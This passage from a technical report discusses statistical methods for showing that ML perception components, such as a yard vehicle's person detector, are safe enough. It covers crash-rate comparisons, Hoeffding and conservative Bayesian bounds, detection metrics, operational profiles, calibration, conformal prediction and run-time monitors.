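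An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the direction of the result but not every number. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions by city, which range from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Waymo, however, reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city. The two comparisons evidently count different crashes, and this probably explains more of the gap between 35% and 90% than chance does. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that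 crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers.

Waymo's mileage is now sufficient to show fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, but not to settle the rate of deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had covered by June 2026. The fleet was then adding some 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in July. That total is enough only if nobody has died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so that category alone does not show whether anyone has died. Showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, which the fleet would need more than 20 years to cover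 at the same pace. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, since it includes rural roads and Waymo itself advises against national averages. The formula also assumes one unchanging system, while a fleet's software changes over the years.

### The proposal to certify 10⁻⁹ with Hoeffding's inequality

Human driving at 25 miles an hour has a death rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 270 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl still adopt 10⁻⁹ per operating hour as the limit for the camera system of an automatic emergency brake, and propose to verify it statistically.

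Levy and Perl's procedure starts with images of pedestrians that the network classifies correctly. For each image, a program makes many randomly disturbed copies, with added glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to calculate the probability that a disturbance produces an error. The program averages the probabilities over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can lie from the true average, to allow for sampling error. They say the inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size needed for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they do not calculate it.

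The formulation has problems that a larger sample would not fix. The target is a rate per hour, but the procedure estimates a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images, so if a single wrong image counted as a failure, the probability per image would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The procedure also starts only from correctly classified images, so it leaves out every pedestrian the network misses without any disturbance, and a network that missed 1 pedestrian in 100 in perfect conditions could still pass.

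The bell curve is a further weakness, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data to check the fit. Levy and Perl cite a validation on a language model in which the method gave 94.44% and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That agreement is good enough for most purposes, but the difference is more than a million times as large as a probability of 10⁻⁹. Their braking example contains no test results.

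The missing sample size is easy to supply. In its usual additive form, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 1 − c gives

n = ln(1/(1 − c)) / (2t²)

For t = 10⁻⁹ and c = 0.99, the additive bound requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, and that is enough only if the sample average is zero. The failure-free formula needs about 4.6 × 10⁹ samples for the same claim, 500 million times fewer. At 1,000 images a second, the smaller test would take 53 days and the larger one 73 million years. For the yard's target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the additive bound would require about 150 million encounters instead of 29,956.

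The additive bound requires so many samples because it has to hold for any average between 0 and 1, including one near one half, where results vary most. When failures are rare, nearly every result is the same, so the sample average hardly varies. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper inequality, which requires the same 4.6 × 10⁹ samples as the failure-free formula when the sample average is zero. A developer could run that many disturbed images on a computer, but this would measure the failure rate under artificial disturbances of the chosen photographs, not the failure rate on the road.

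### Conservative Bayesian inference

Earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed for targets like the yard's. If the developers have only 10,000 encounters without a miss, the failure-free formula gives just 63% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. But they may also have simulation results, or the record of a similar detector in another yard.

A Bayesian assessor would put this knowledge into the prior, but nobody has evidence detailed enough to justify a whole distribution. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only what the earlier evidence justifies, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the calculation uses the one least favourable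 to the claim. Salako and Zhao's worst-case analysis of clustered failures uses the same idea.

For the yard, finding this prior takes two steps. The 90% belongs to detectors with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ or less, all of which satisfy the claim. A clean test does least for this group if the whole 90% sits at its worst permitted value, exactly 10⁻⁵, because better detectors would be more likely to produce a clean record. The other 10% does most damage if it sits just above 10⁻⁴. There the claim is false, but the detector is still as likely as a failing detector can be to get through the test. The remaining belief in the claim is then

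0.9 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 · (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 · (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰]

which is 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or 95.7%. Any other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least this much. The 95.7% is a degree of belief and the 63% is a confidence level, so the two are not directly comparable.

The result depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Belief before the test that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ | Belief in "below 10⁻⁴" after 10,000 clean encounters | Clean encounters needed for 95% belief |
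|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.1% | about 32,700 |
| 70% | 85.2% | about 23,300 |
| 90% | 95.7% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | 97.9% | none |

With a 50% belief, the developers would need more than the 29,956 encounters of the ordinary test, so weak earlier evidence is hardly worth using. The method also depends on the gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. If the assessor were 90% sure only that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, the least favourable prior would put all its probability at 10⁻⁴ or just above it. A test without failures could not distinguish between detectors with these failure probabilities, so the belief would stay at 90% however long the test lasted.

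### Does the prior carry the result?

Critics can object that most of the final confidence came from the assessor's prior belief. Anyone who is 90% sure of 10⁻⁵ is already at least 90% sure of 10⁻⁴, and the 10,000 encounters only raised that to 95.7%. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary priors in 1993. In their example, an assessor could conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system had a 50% chance of surviving a million hours only if they had given it a 46% chance before the test began.

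One reply is that the conservative method at least limits how much the assessor can assume. The shape of an ordinary prior can add optimism that nobody notices or defends. The conservative method takes only one statement containing two numbers, which a sceptic can challenge directly. The result also shows how much the test reduced the doubt, in this case from 10% to 4.3%.

Littlewood and Strigini answered more broadly in 2011 that doubt about a claim exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and they regard it as a benefit if the calculation reveals little ground for confidence. Approval without numbers also relies on earlier evidence, since an authority that accepts a good development process believes such processes usually work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, likewise combine subjective confidence with failure-free operation to get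 worst-case estimates of reliability.

These replies justify the method but not the 90% figure, which needs its own justification. If it came from a supplier's record alone, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would require eight earlier detectors, all successful. Success means a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵, and showing this at 95% confidence for a single detector takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. The eight would also have to resemble the new one closely, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

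Another possible source is evidence about the network itself. Dong and colleagues divide the inputs into small regions, estimate how reliably the network classifies each one correctly under small changes, and weight the results by how often each region occurs in operation. They present this as a way to supply the prior knowledge that earlier Bayesian work had assumed. Such evidence is more direct than a supplier's record, but it depends on knowing the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini treat a careful development process as evidence that a program may contain no faults. This is less helpful for a detector than for ordinary code, because nobody expects a person detector to be perfect.

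The assessor should set the 90% before the test, whatever its source, and must not use the same encounters both to form the prior and as test results.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not overturn the 1993 argument. If an assessor were 90% sure that a flight computer's failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a million failure-free hours would raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour from 90% to 90.01%.

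## Performance metrics and representative test data

Every calculation so far has used the number of encounters and the number of misses. The developers of a person detector usually have a collection of labelled images instead, along with a few scores for how well the detector's output matches the labels. Nobody can tell from those scores alone which errors could hurt someone, or how often the conditions that cause those errors occur in the yard.

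### What the usual metrics measure

The yard detector draws a box around each person it finds, and evaluation software compares these boxes with the ones that human annotators drew. A match is a true positive (TP), a box with no person in it is a false positive (FP), and a person without a matching box is a false negative (FN). The two most common scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

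Precision is the share of reported people who are really there, and recall is the share of real people whom the detector reports. Developers can trade one for the other by moving the score threshold above which the detector reports a person. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. It is the standard metric for detection, according to *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Averaging it over several kinds of object gives *mean average precision* (mAP). These averages are useful for comparing networks, but a vehicle in service runs its detector at one threshold, and the detector can perform much worse there than on average.

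Overlap determines whether a box counts as a match. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and a common rule accepts a match at 0.5 or more. If a detector places a 10 m trailer 1 m too far away, the boxes share 9 m out of 11 m, an IoU of 0.82. Placing it 1 m too near also gives 0.82, but only the first error could make the vehicle brake too late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises overlap measures in general for failing to separate safe errors from unsafe ones, and *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts overestimated distances among the unsafe errors.

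The term "false-alarm rate" has several definitions, which can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 empty images, a rate of 0.01%. At ten images a second, a vehicle that braked on every false alarm would make 3.6 unnecessary stops an hour, or 72 in a 20-hour day. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark with simulated pedestrians, measures false alarms at the level of braking. It divides the braking events without a crossing pedestrian by all braking events. If the vehicle also braked for 20 crossing pedestrians that day, its false-alarm rate by this definition would be 72 out of 92, or 78%. Unnecessary stops are a safety problem too, because a vehicle behind may not stop in time and annoyed staff may look for a way to switch the detector off.

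### How a good average hides a hazard

A test set might contain 10,000 people, 9,900 upright and 100 crouching beside trailers. A detector that finds 9,890 of the upright people and 60 of the crouching people has a recall of 99.5%, but it misses 40% of the people who are least able to jump aside.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) analyzes a street scene from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. Two of the four missed objects were safety-critical, and one of these was a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed. The proposed metric includes collision severity as a multiplying factor. This factor was zero for the cyclist, so the whole scene scored zero.

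Other proposals adapt recall to account for risk. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates it separately for groups of objects with different collision risks. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives each object a criticality and divides the summed criticality of the detected objects by that of all objects. Both need a rule for deciding who is at risk. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that rules based on time to collision usually assume that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction. On that assumption, a worker walking parallel to the yard vehicle, 3 m to its side, would never collide with it, but the worker could turn and be in its path two seconds later. Reachability analysis avoids this mistake by considering everywhere the worker could get to in a given time.

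Reachability is the better rule for the yard, where people change direction constantly. Weighted scores help the engineers choose between detectors and find dangerous weaknesses, but a safety-weighted recall of 0.98 is not a failure probability, so the statistical methods for demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 do not apply to it directly. To use those methods, the engineers have to count failed encounters.

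### From images to encounters

If a person is in view for nine seconds while the vehicle approaches at 2 m/s, the log contains 90 images of that person. These images all come from one encounter, so they count as one test. If the vehicle needs 4 m to stop, it must brake at least two seconds before it would reach the person, so the detector has 70 images in which to find them. If the detector misses the person in the first 60 images but finds them in the last 30, the vehicle can still stop in time, although recall over the 90 images is only 33%.

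A person who steps out from behind a trailer 5 m ahead is in view for 25 images, and the vehicle must brake by the fifth. A detector that misses the person in the first five images and finds them in the other 20 has a recall of 80%, but the vehicle cannot stop in time.

Even a long test cannot establish how often a detector fails on a demand if it measures only the proportion of images missed. A detector that misses 10% of all images might miss each person in a few scattered images and never fail on a demand, or it might miss one person in ten completely and fail on 10% of demands. Treating images as independent would put the chance of missing someone in all 70 usable images at 0.1⁷⁰, which is far too low if the cause is a dark coat that the person wears in every image.

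*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains why failures cluster in software generally. Inputs tend to change gradually, so once they enter a region where the program fails, they stay there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Independence is more plausible when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between them.

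Dong and colleagues avoid counting near-copies by treating only the first image that shows an object as an input. That suits a classifier, but in the yard a miss in the first image is usually harmless, and a detection in the first image is no use if the detector then loses the person. Scoring each encounter as a whole against its braking deadline is better. Developers should also split their data into training and test sets by encounter, because splitting the images at random would test the network on near-copies of its training images.

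### The operational domain and the operational profile

The *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is allowed to work, such as day or night, in dry weather or rain, at up to 2 m/s. Two yards with the same domain can have different operational profiles (Q in the earlier formula) if one does more of its work at night.

Take a detector that misses 1 person in 100,000 by day (10⁻⁵) and 1 in 1,000 at night (10⁻³). In a test set with 10% of its encounters at night, its failure probability is

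0.9 · 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 · 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 · 10⁻⁴

which is only just above the owner's limit. If half of the real encounters happen at night, it is

0.5 · 10⁻⁵ + 0.5 · 10⁻³ ≈ 5 · 10⁻⁴

or 1 miss in 2,000 encounters, five times the limit. Testing only by day would be worse still, since this detector has a 74% chance of getting through 29,956 daytime encounters without a miss.

Engineers who know the profile can correct for an unbalanced test set by measuring the miss rate separately for day and night, then weighting each rate by its share of real encounters. This corrects the estimate but does not make up for having too few night encounters. A set of 29,956 encounters with 10% at night contains about 2,996 night encounters. Even if the detector handles every encounter correctly, its miss rate at night could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. With half of real encounters at night, the test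 therefore supports an overall miss rate of only 1 in 2,000.

Without a profile, the engineers can rely only on the domain, so the detector must meet the target in the worst condition the domain allows. For this yard, that requires 29,956 clean encounters at night alone. It is usually cheaper to establish the profile from shift rosters, gate records and site cameras, or from vehicles that run the detector in "shadow mode", without letting it control the brakes. The training data are a poor guide to the profile because, as Dong and colleagues note, developers often balance them so that the network learns every category well.

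### A reliability model built from small cells

A detector's miss rate can vary a great deal even within daytime or nighttime conditions. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version of a model that applies the same weighted sum to thousands of small regions. Dong and colleagues extended the model. They demonstrate it on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

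The first step is to divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues estimated the necessary size from the distances between differently labelled points in the data. They chose cells 0.004 wide in a square of width 1, which gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250).

Next, they estimate Qᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i. *Kernel density estimation* places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The estimate of Qᵢ is the height of this sum at the centre of the cell, multiplied by the cell's area. This assumes that the data follow the operational profile.

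The third step estimates fᵢ, the chance that the network misclassifies an input from cell i. The program draws random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. If all the labelled data in the cell share one label, the method uses that as the correct label. If the labels conflict, it conservatively sets fᵢ to 1. If the cell has no data, it treats the label the network gives most often there as correct.

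Finally, the model combines the cells:

p = Σ Qᵢ · fᵢ

Both factors are estimates, so each has a mean E and a variance V, which measures its uncertainty. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

V(p) = Σ [ E(fᵢ)² · V(Qᵢ) + E(Qᵢ)² · V(fᵢ) + V(fᵢ) · V(Qᵢ) ]

Adding 1.96 standard deviations to the mean gives an upper bound at 97.5% confidence, provided that the total roughly follows a bell curve.

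For the Siemens problem, Dong and colleagues report a misclassification probability of 0.004891 and an implausibly tight upper bound of 0.004899. The variance they list, 0.000004, gives that bound only if it is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088. The network's error on ordinary test data was 0.018, higher than either bound, although the error on test data that follow the profile is a direct measure of the same probability.

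Part of the gap may come from the empty cells. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote adopts the wrong label and the method records no errors. Dong and colleagues concede that relying on the vote is a strong assumption where the network performs very poorly, and they suggest paying people to label more points there. They also admit that independence is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells share the same bumps, so an error in the profile usually affects them together, and the formula then understates the uncertainty.

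### From points to images

The full division into cells is impossible for photographs. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and even splitting the range of each number in half would produce so many cells that their count would have more than 59,000 digits.

Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network, a *variational autoencoder*, to compress each image to a few numbers and rebuild an approximate image from them. They estimate the profile in the compressed space, where similar-looking images lie close together. In place of a cell, they use a neighbourhood of small pixel changes around each rebuilt image. They then test a random sample of these neighbourhoods and average the results, weighted by the estimated profile.

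Errors inside a neighbourhood can be extremely rare, so the program searches for them in rounds. In each round, it keeps about a tenth of the samples, those closest to an error, and generates new ones from them. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the probability of an error. For one handwritten digit, the result was 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. This probability applies only to random noise around that image and is not evidence about errors on other people's handwriting.

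The method gave these results on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). *Adversarial training* means training on images that a program has altered to fool the network.

| Images and training | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
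| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the ordinary error but cut the estimated misclassification probability by more than two-thirds. Which network is better depends on whether real operation looks more like new photographs or like noisy versions of familiar ones. On MNIST, the estimate for the normal network is about one-fiftieth of its test error, probably because the rebuilt images are cleaner than real ones and a few of them receive most of the weight. Such a figure is not suitable for use in a safety claim as the component's failure probability.

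In the underwater-vehicle study, the vehicle followed a route through a simulated wave tank and had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Its detector was trained on images of a larger simulated pool. The autoencoder compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to 8, and each pixel value could change by up to 0.06 within a neighbourhood. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mAP on test images from 0.917 to 0.854 but raised the model's estimate of its reliability.

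In the ground-vehicle study, Dong and colleagues used a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced mAP from 0.988 to 0.801, and they conclude that a loss of accuracy this large can make the component less reliable overall. Because mAP is an average, it does not show how much the loss varied between signs. The score for the crossing sign hardly changed, at 0.985, while the score for the one-way sign fell from 0.990 to 0.520.

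The team also applied the method to a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Because the tree has only 11 inputs, they could check the estimate against 100,000 random samples, and the two agreed. This is good support for the method where inputs are few. For images, the uncertainty calculation covers only the choice of neighbourhoods, not possible errors in the profile or the local estimates. The model also covers only classification. The team left position, tracking and the timing of detection, on which the yard's braking deadline depends, to future work. The model's best use in the yard would be to compare versions of the detector and show where they are fragile.

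### Checking the data in practice

Every method above depends on data that resemble the yard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find out how developers can check for this resemblance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project between 2022 and 2024. They also studied robustness and generalisation bounds, which are theoretical limits on how much worse a model performs on new data. EASA (2024) has used the first findings in its guidance on AI.

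EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) calls a data set *complete* if it sufficiently covers the whole operational domain, and *representative* if its key characteristics are distributed as in real use. One night image for every thousand day images may help to make the yard's data complete, but such data are not representative of a yard that works half its hours in the dark. The MLEAP project's collision-avoidance data for drones, for example, are complete because they come from tables that contain every permitted input, but some manoeuvres occur far more often in them than others.

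The consortium found more than 80 methods for assessing these properties and selected about 20 for testing. One of the more practical methods lists every combination of conditions and identifies those with too few examples. With four kinds of light, four of weather, six postures and five kinds of load, the yard has 480 combinations, and the list might show that there are no photographs of a crouching person in fog. The result depends on how many examples count as enough, and the method works only for conditions that somebody has recorded.

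The consortium also used photographs of damaged aircraft to test a method that plots images as points on a chart. Adding artificially altered copies made the points denser but reduced the area they covered. The consortium interpreted this as better completeness and worse representativeness, but by its own definitions a smaller area should count against completeness. Such plots are a reason to look at the images again, but they do not measure completeness or representativeness.

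The aircraft collection had 3,659 training images of dents and 28 of lightning strikes, and its test set had 522 of dents and 3 of lightning strikes. A network that recognised every dent and no lightning strike would be right on 99.4% of the test images. Even if it got all three lightning strikes right, its true error rate on lightning strikes could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The developers were aiming for over 95% accuracy. To show that for lightning strikes at the same confidence, they would need 59 test images of lightning strikes, all classified correctly.

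Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf program, flagged 7.7% of the dent training images as blurry and 3.9% as near-duplicates. It also flagged 120 probable labelling errors among 60,000 MNIST images, or 1 in 500. At that rate, the yard's 29,956 test encounters would contain about 60 wrong labels, compared with about three real misses by a detector exactly at the limit. People therefore have to review every apparent miss and a sample of the apparent successes before relying on the count.

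EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and concludes that no tested tool isolates even a few of them. All the methods need expert analysis. The report recommends using the operational domain to decide in advance which data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find where the data are still too thin. It also asks what 95% accuracy means if nobody has examined how the other 5% of results are distributed. This matters greatly in the yard, where the misses could be scattered or could all involve people crouching at night.

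### What simulation can replace

A simulator can produce fog, darkness and a crouching person on demand, and nobody gets hurt if the vehicle fails to stop. Engineers can also repeat one encounter with a heavier trailer or a wet surface and see when braking comes too late. *HABIT* also uses impact speed to estimate the chance of serious injury. Its formula gives 43% at 10 m/s and 7% at 2 m/s, but also 4% at zero speed, so it is not reliable at the low speeds of a yard vehicle.

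Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary for autonomous systems, provided that engineers can justify its realism, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world testing confirms it. The third condition limits how much real testing a simulator can replace. Suppose 1 real encounter in 1,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as glare from a wet trailer, and the detector misses one person in five in that situation. These misses alone contribute 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, twice the yard's limit, and a billion simulated encounters would not reveal them.

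The engineers could recreate real encounters in the simulator and check whether the detector fails in both. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters produce a failure in reality but not in simulation, they would need 29,956 real encounters without such a case, and they could use those encounters to test the detector directly.

Simulation is more valuable for deciding which situations to test. If it shows that the detector performs poorly on people crouching in fog, the engineers can stage that situation in the yard with a dummy. If such encounters make up 1 in 1,000 of the total, a 1% miss rate in them adds 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability. Demonstrating a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a miss. A team could stage these in a few days, whereas the fleet of fifty vehicles would need about ten months to encounter that many people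 crouching in fog by chance.

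## Model confidence scores and fallback during operation

Tests before release show how often the yard detector misses people, but not which people it will miss. If the vehicle could recognise during an encounter that the detector was probably wrong, it could slow down or stop. The detector already attaches a confidence score to every box it draws, but these scores may not be reliable enough for the vehicle to trust a box with a score of 0.99 and be careful only with the rest.

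### Why 0.99 need not mean 99%

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the share of correct outputs among all outputs with that score. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of their day were usually overconfident. Training lowers a penalty that shrinks as the network gives the right answer a higher score. Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, it can lower the penalty further only by pushing its scores closer to 1. It then gives similarly high scores to new images, on which it is right less often. Some newer kinds of network are better calibrated from the start, but developers have to check this for each one.

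The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by score, and for each bin they compare the average score with the share of correct outputs:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, n is the total, accₘ is the share that is correct and confₘ is the average score. Suppose the yard detector draws 1,000 boxes:

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Boxes that contain a person | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
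|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 55% | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.075, so the scores are off by 7.5 percentage points on average.

That average can hide a much larger error. If 600 of the 700 boxes in the top bin come from daytime and 95% of them are right, but only 60% of the 100 night boxes are right, the bin as a whole is still right 90% of the time. A score of 0.95 is then accurate by day but far too high at night. A more basic limitation is that the table contains only boxes. A person the detector misses completely has no box and no score, so even perfectly calibrated scores give no warning.

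### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction worked best on most of their image collections. Before it produces scores, a network computes a raw number z for each possible answer. *Temperature scaling* divides all these numbers by one constant T, the temperature, before converting them to scores:

score of answer k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

If the raw numbers are 4.6 for "person" and 0 for "no person", the ordinary score (T = 1) is 0.99. With T = 2, it drops to 0.91. Developers choose the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images held out from training. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this adjustment reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.49%, because it overfitted the small set of images used to tune it.

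Temperature scaling does not change which answer has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. In a detector that only distinguishes "person" from "no person", it does not change the ranking of the boxes either, so developers who rescale the scores and move the threshold to match get the same boxes as before. The correction also depends on the conditions in which they fitted the temperature T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training conditions.

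### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method with about 500 calibration examples and a target of 90%. Applied to a network that labels objects in the yard, it has four steps:

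1. The developers collect 500 labelled images that the network has not seen.
2. For each image, they subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the network was badly wrong.
3. They sort the 500 results and pick the one at position (500 + 1) × 0.9 = 450.9, rounded up to 451. Suppose that the 451st smallest result is 0.85.
4. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

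If the network gives a new object 0.55 for "pallet", 0.30 for "person" and 0.10 for "trailer", the prediction set is "pallet or person", and the vehicle should stop. If the vehicle used only the highest score, it would treat the object as a pallet and drive on.

The guarantee requires the 500 images and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's result is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label if that result is among the 451 smallest, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%.

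This 90% is an average over both new images and possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 500, the true coverage usually lies between about 87% and 93%. This variation matters much more for a target as strict as the yard's. With only 9,999 calibration examples and the largest result as the threshold, the method guarantees an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But there is a 37% chance that the threshold from a particular set fails more often than that. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 examples, the same number as in the failure-free test.

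The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of input separately. If 10% of the objects appear at night, the sets could be right every time by day and wrong every time at night, and coverage would still be 90%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that in a collection of skin images, the overall guarantee held, but the sets contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma, the most dangerous class. Developers can calibrate separately for day and night, with 500 examples of each, but they cannot do this for every individual person. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of crash injuries, cites proofs that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every input without giving uselessly broad sets. Its guarantees therefore cover only groups that its researchers declared in advance.

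Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how a change in conditions affected an object detector. They used a related method, *conformal risk control*, to choose a score threshold at which the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate calibration brought the miss rate at night back within the 20% limit, but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. It also requires the vehicle to detect the current conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog.

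### Uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* estimates the chance of an error from the circumstances in which a model is used instead of from the model's own confidence score. Kläs and Sembach, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, introduced the method with traffic-sign recognition as the example. The wrapper leaves the existing model unchanged and accounts for three sources of error: imperfect model fit, poor input quality, and use outside the intended domain.

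For the first two, a decision tree sorts labelled test cases into groups by conditions such as light, rain and blur, and the developers calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each group. Suppose the yard's daytime group contains 3,000 independent cases and its rainy-night group contains 60, all without error. At 95% confidence, the bounds are 0.1% and 4.9%. The bound is higher where data are scarce, whereas a network's own confidence score often fails to drop there. If there is also a 1% chance that the vehicle is outside its domain, the wrapper counts that as a possible error and raises the daytime estimate from 0.1% to 1.1%.

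Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave more reliable estimates for single answers, and combining the two gave the best prediction sets. Wrappers suit a safety argument because *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines their output as an upper bound at a stated confidence level. That bound still describes a group of inputs. For example, if nobody recorded whether people were crouching, the wrapper's decision tree cannot separate crouching people from upright ones.

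### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and broken assumptions

A *run-time monitor* is a separate function that watches the ML component in operation and triggers a fallback, such as stopping the vehicle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three kinds in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational domain. Another measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images with values that were rare in training. The third compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.

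The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. The figures below follow from the team's results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

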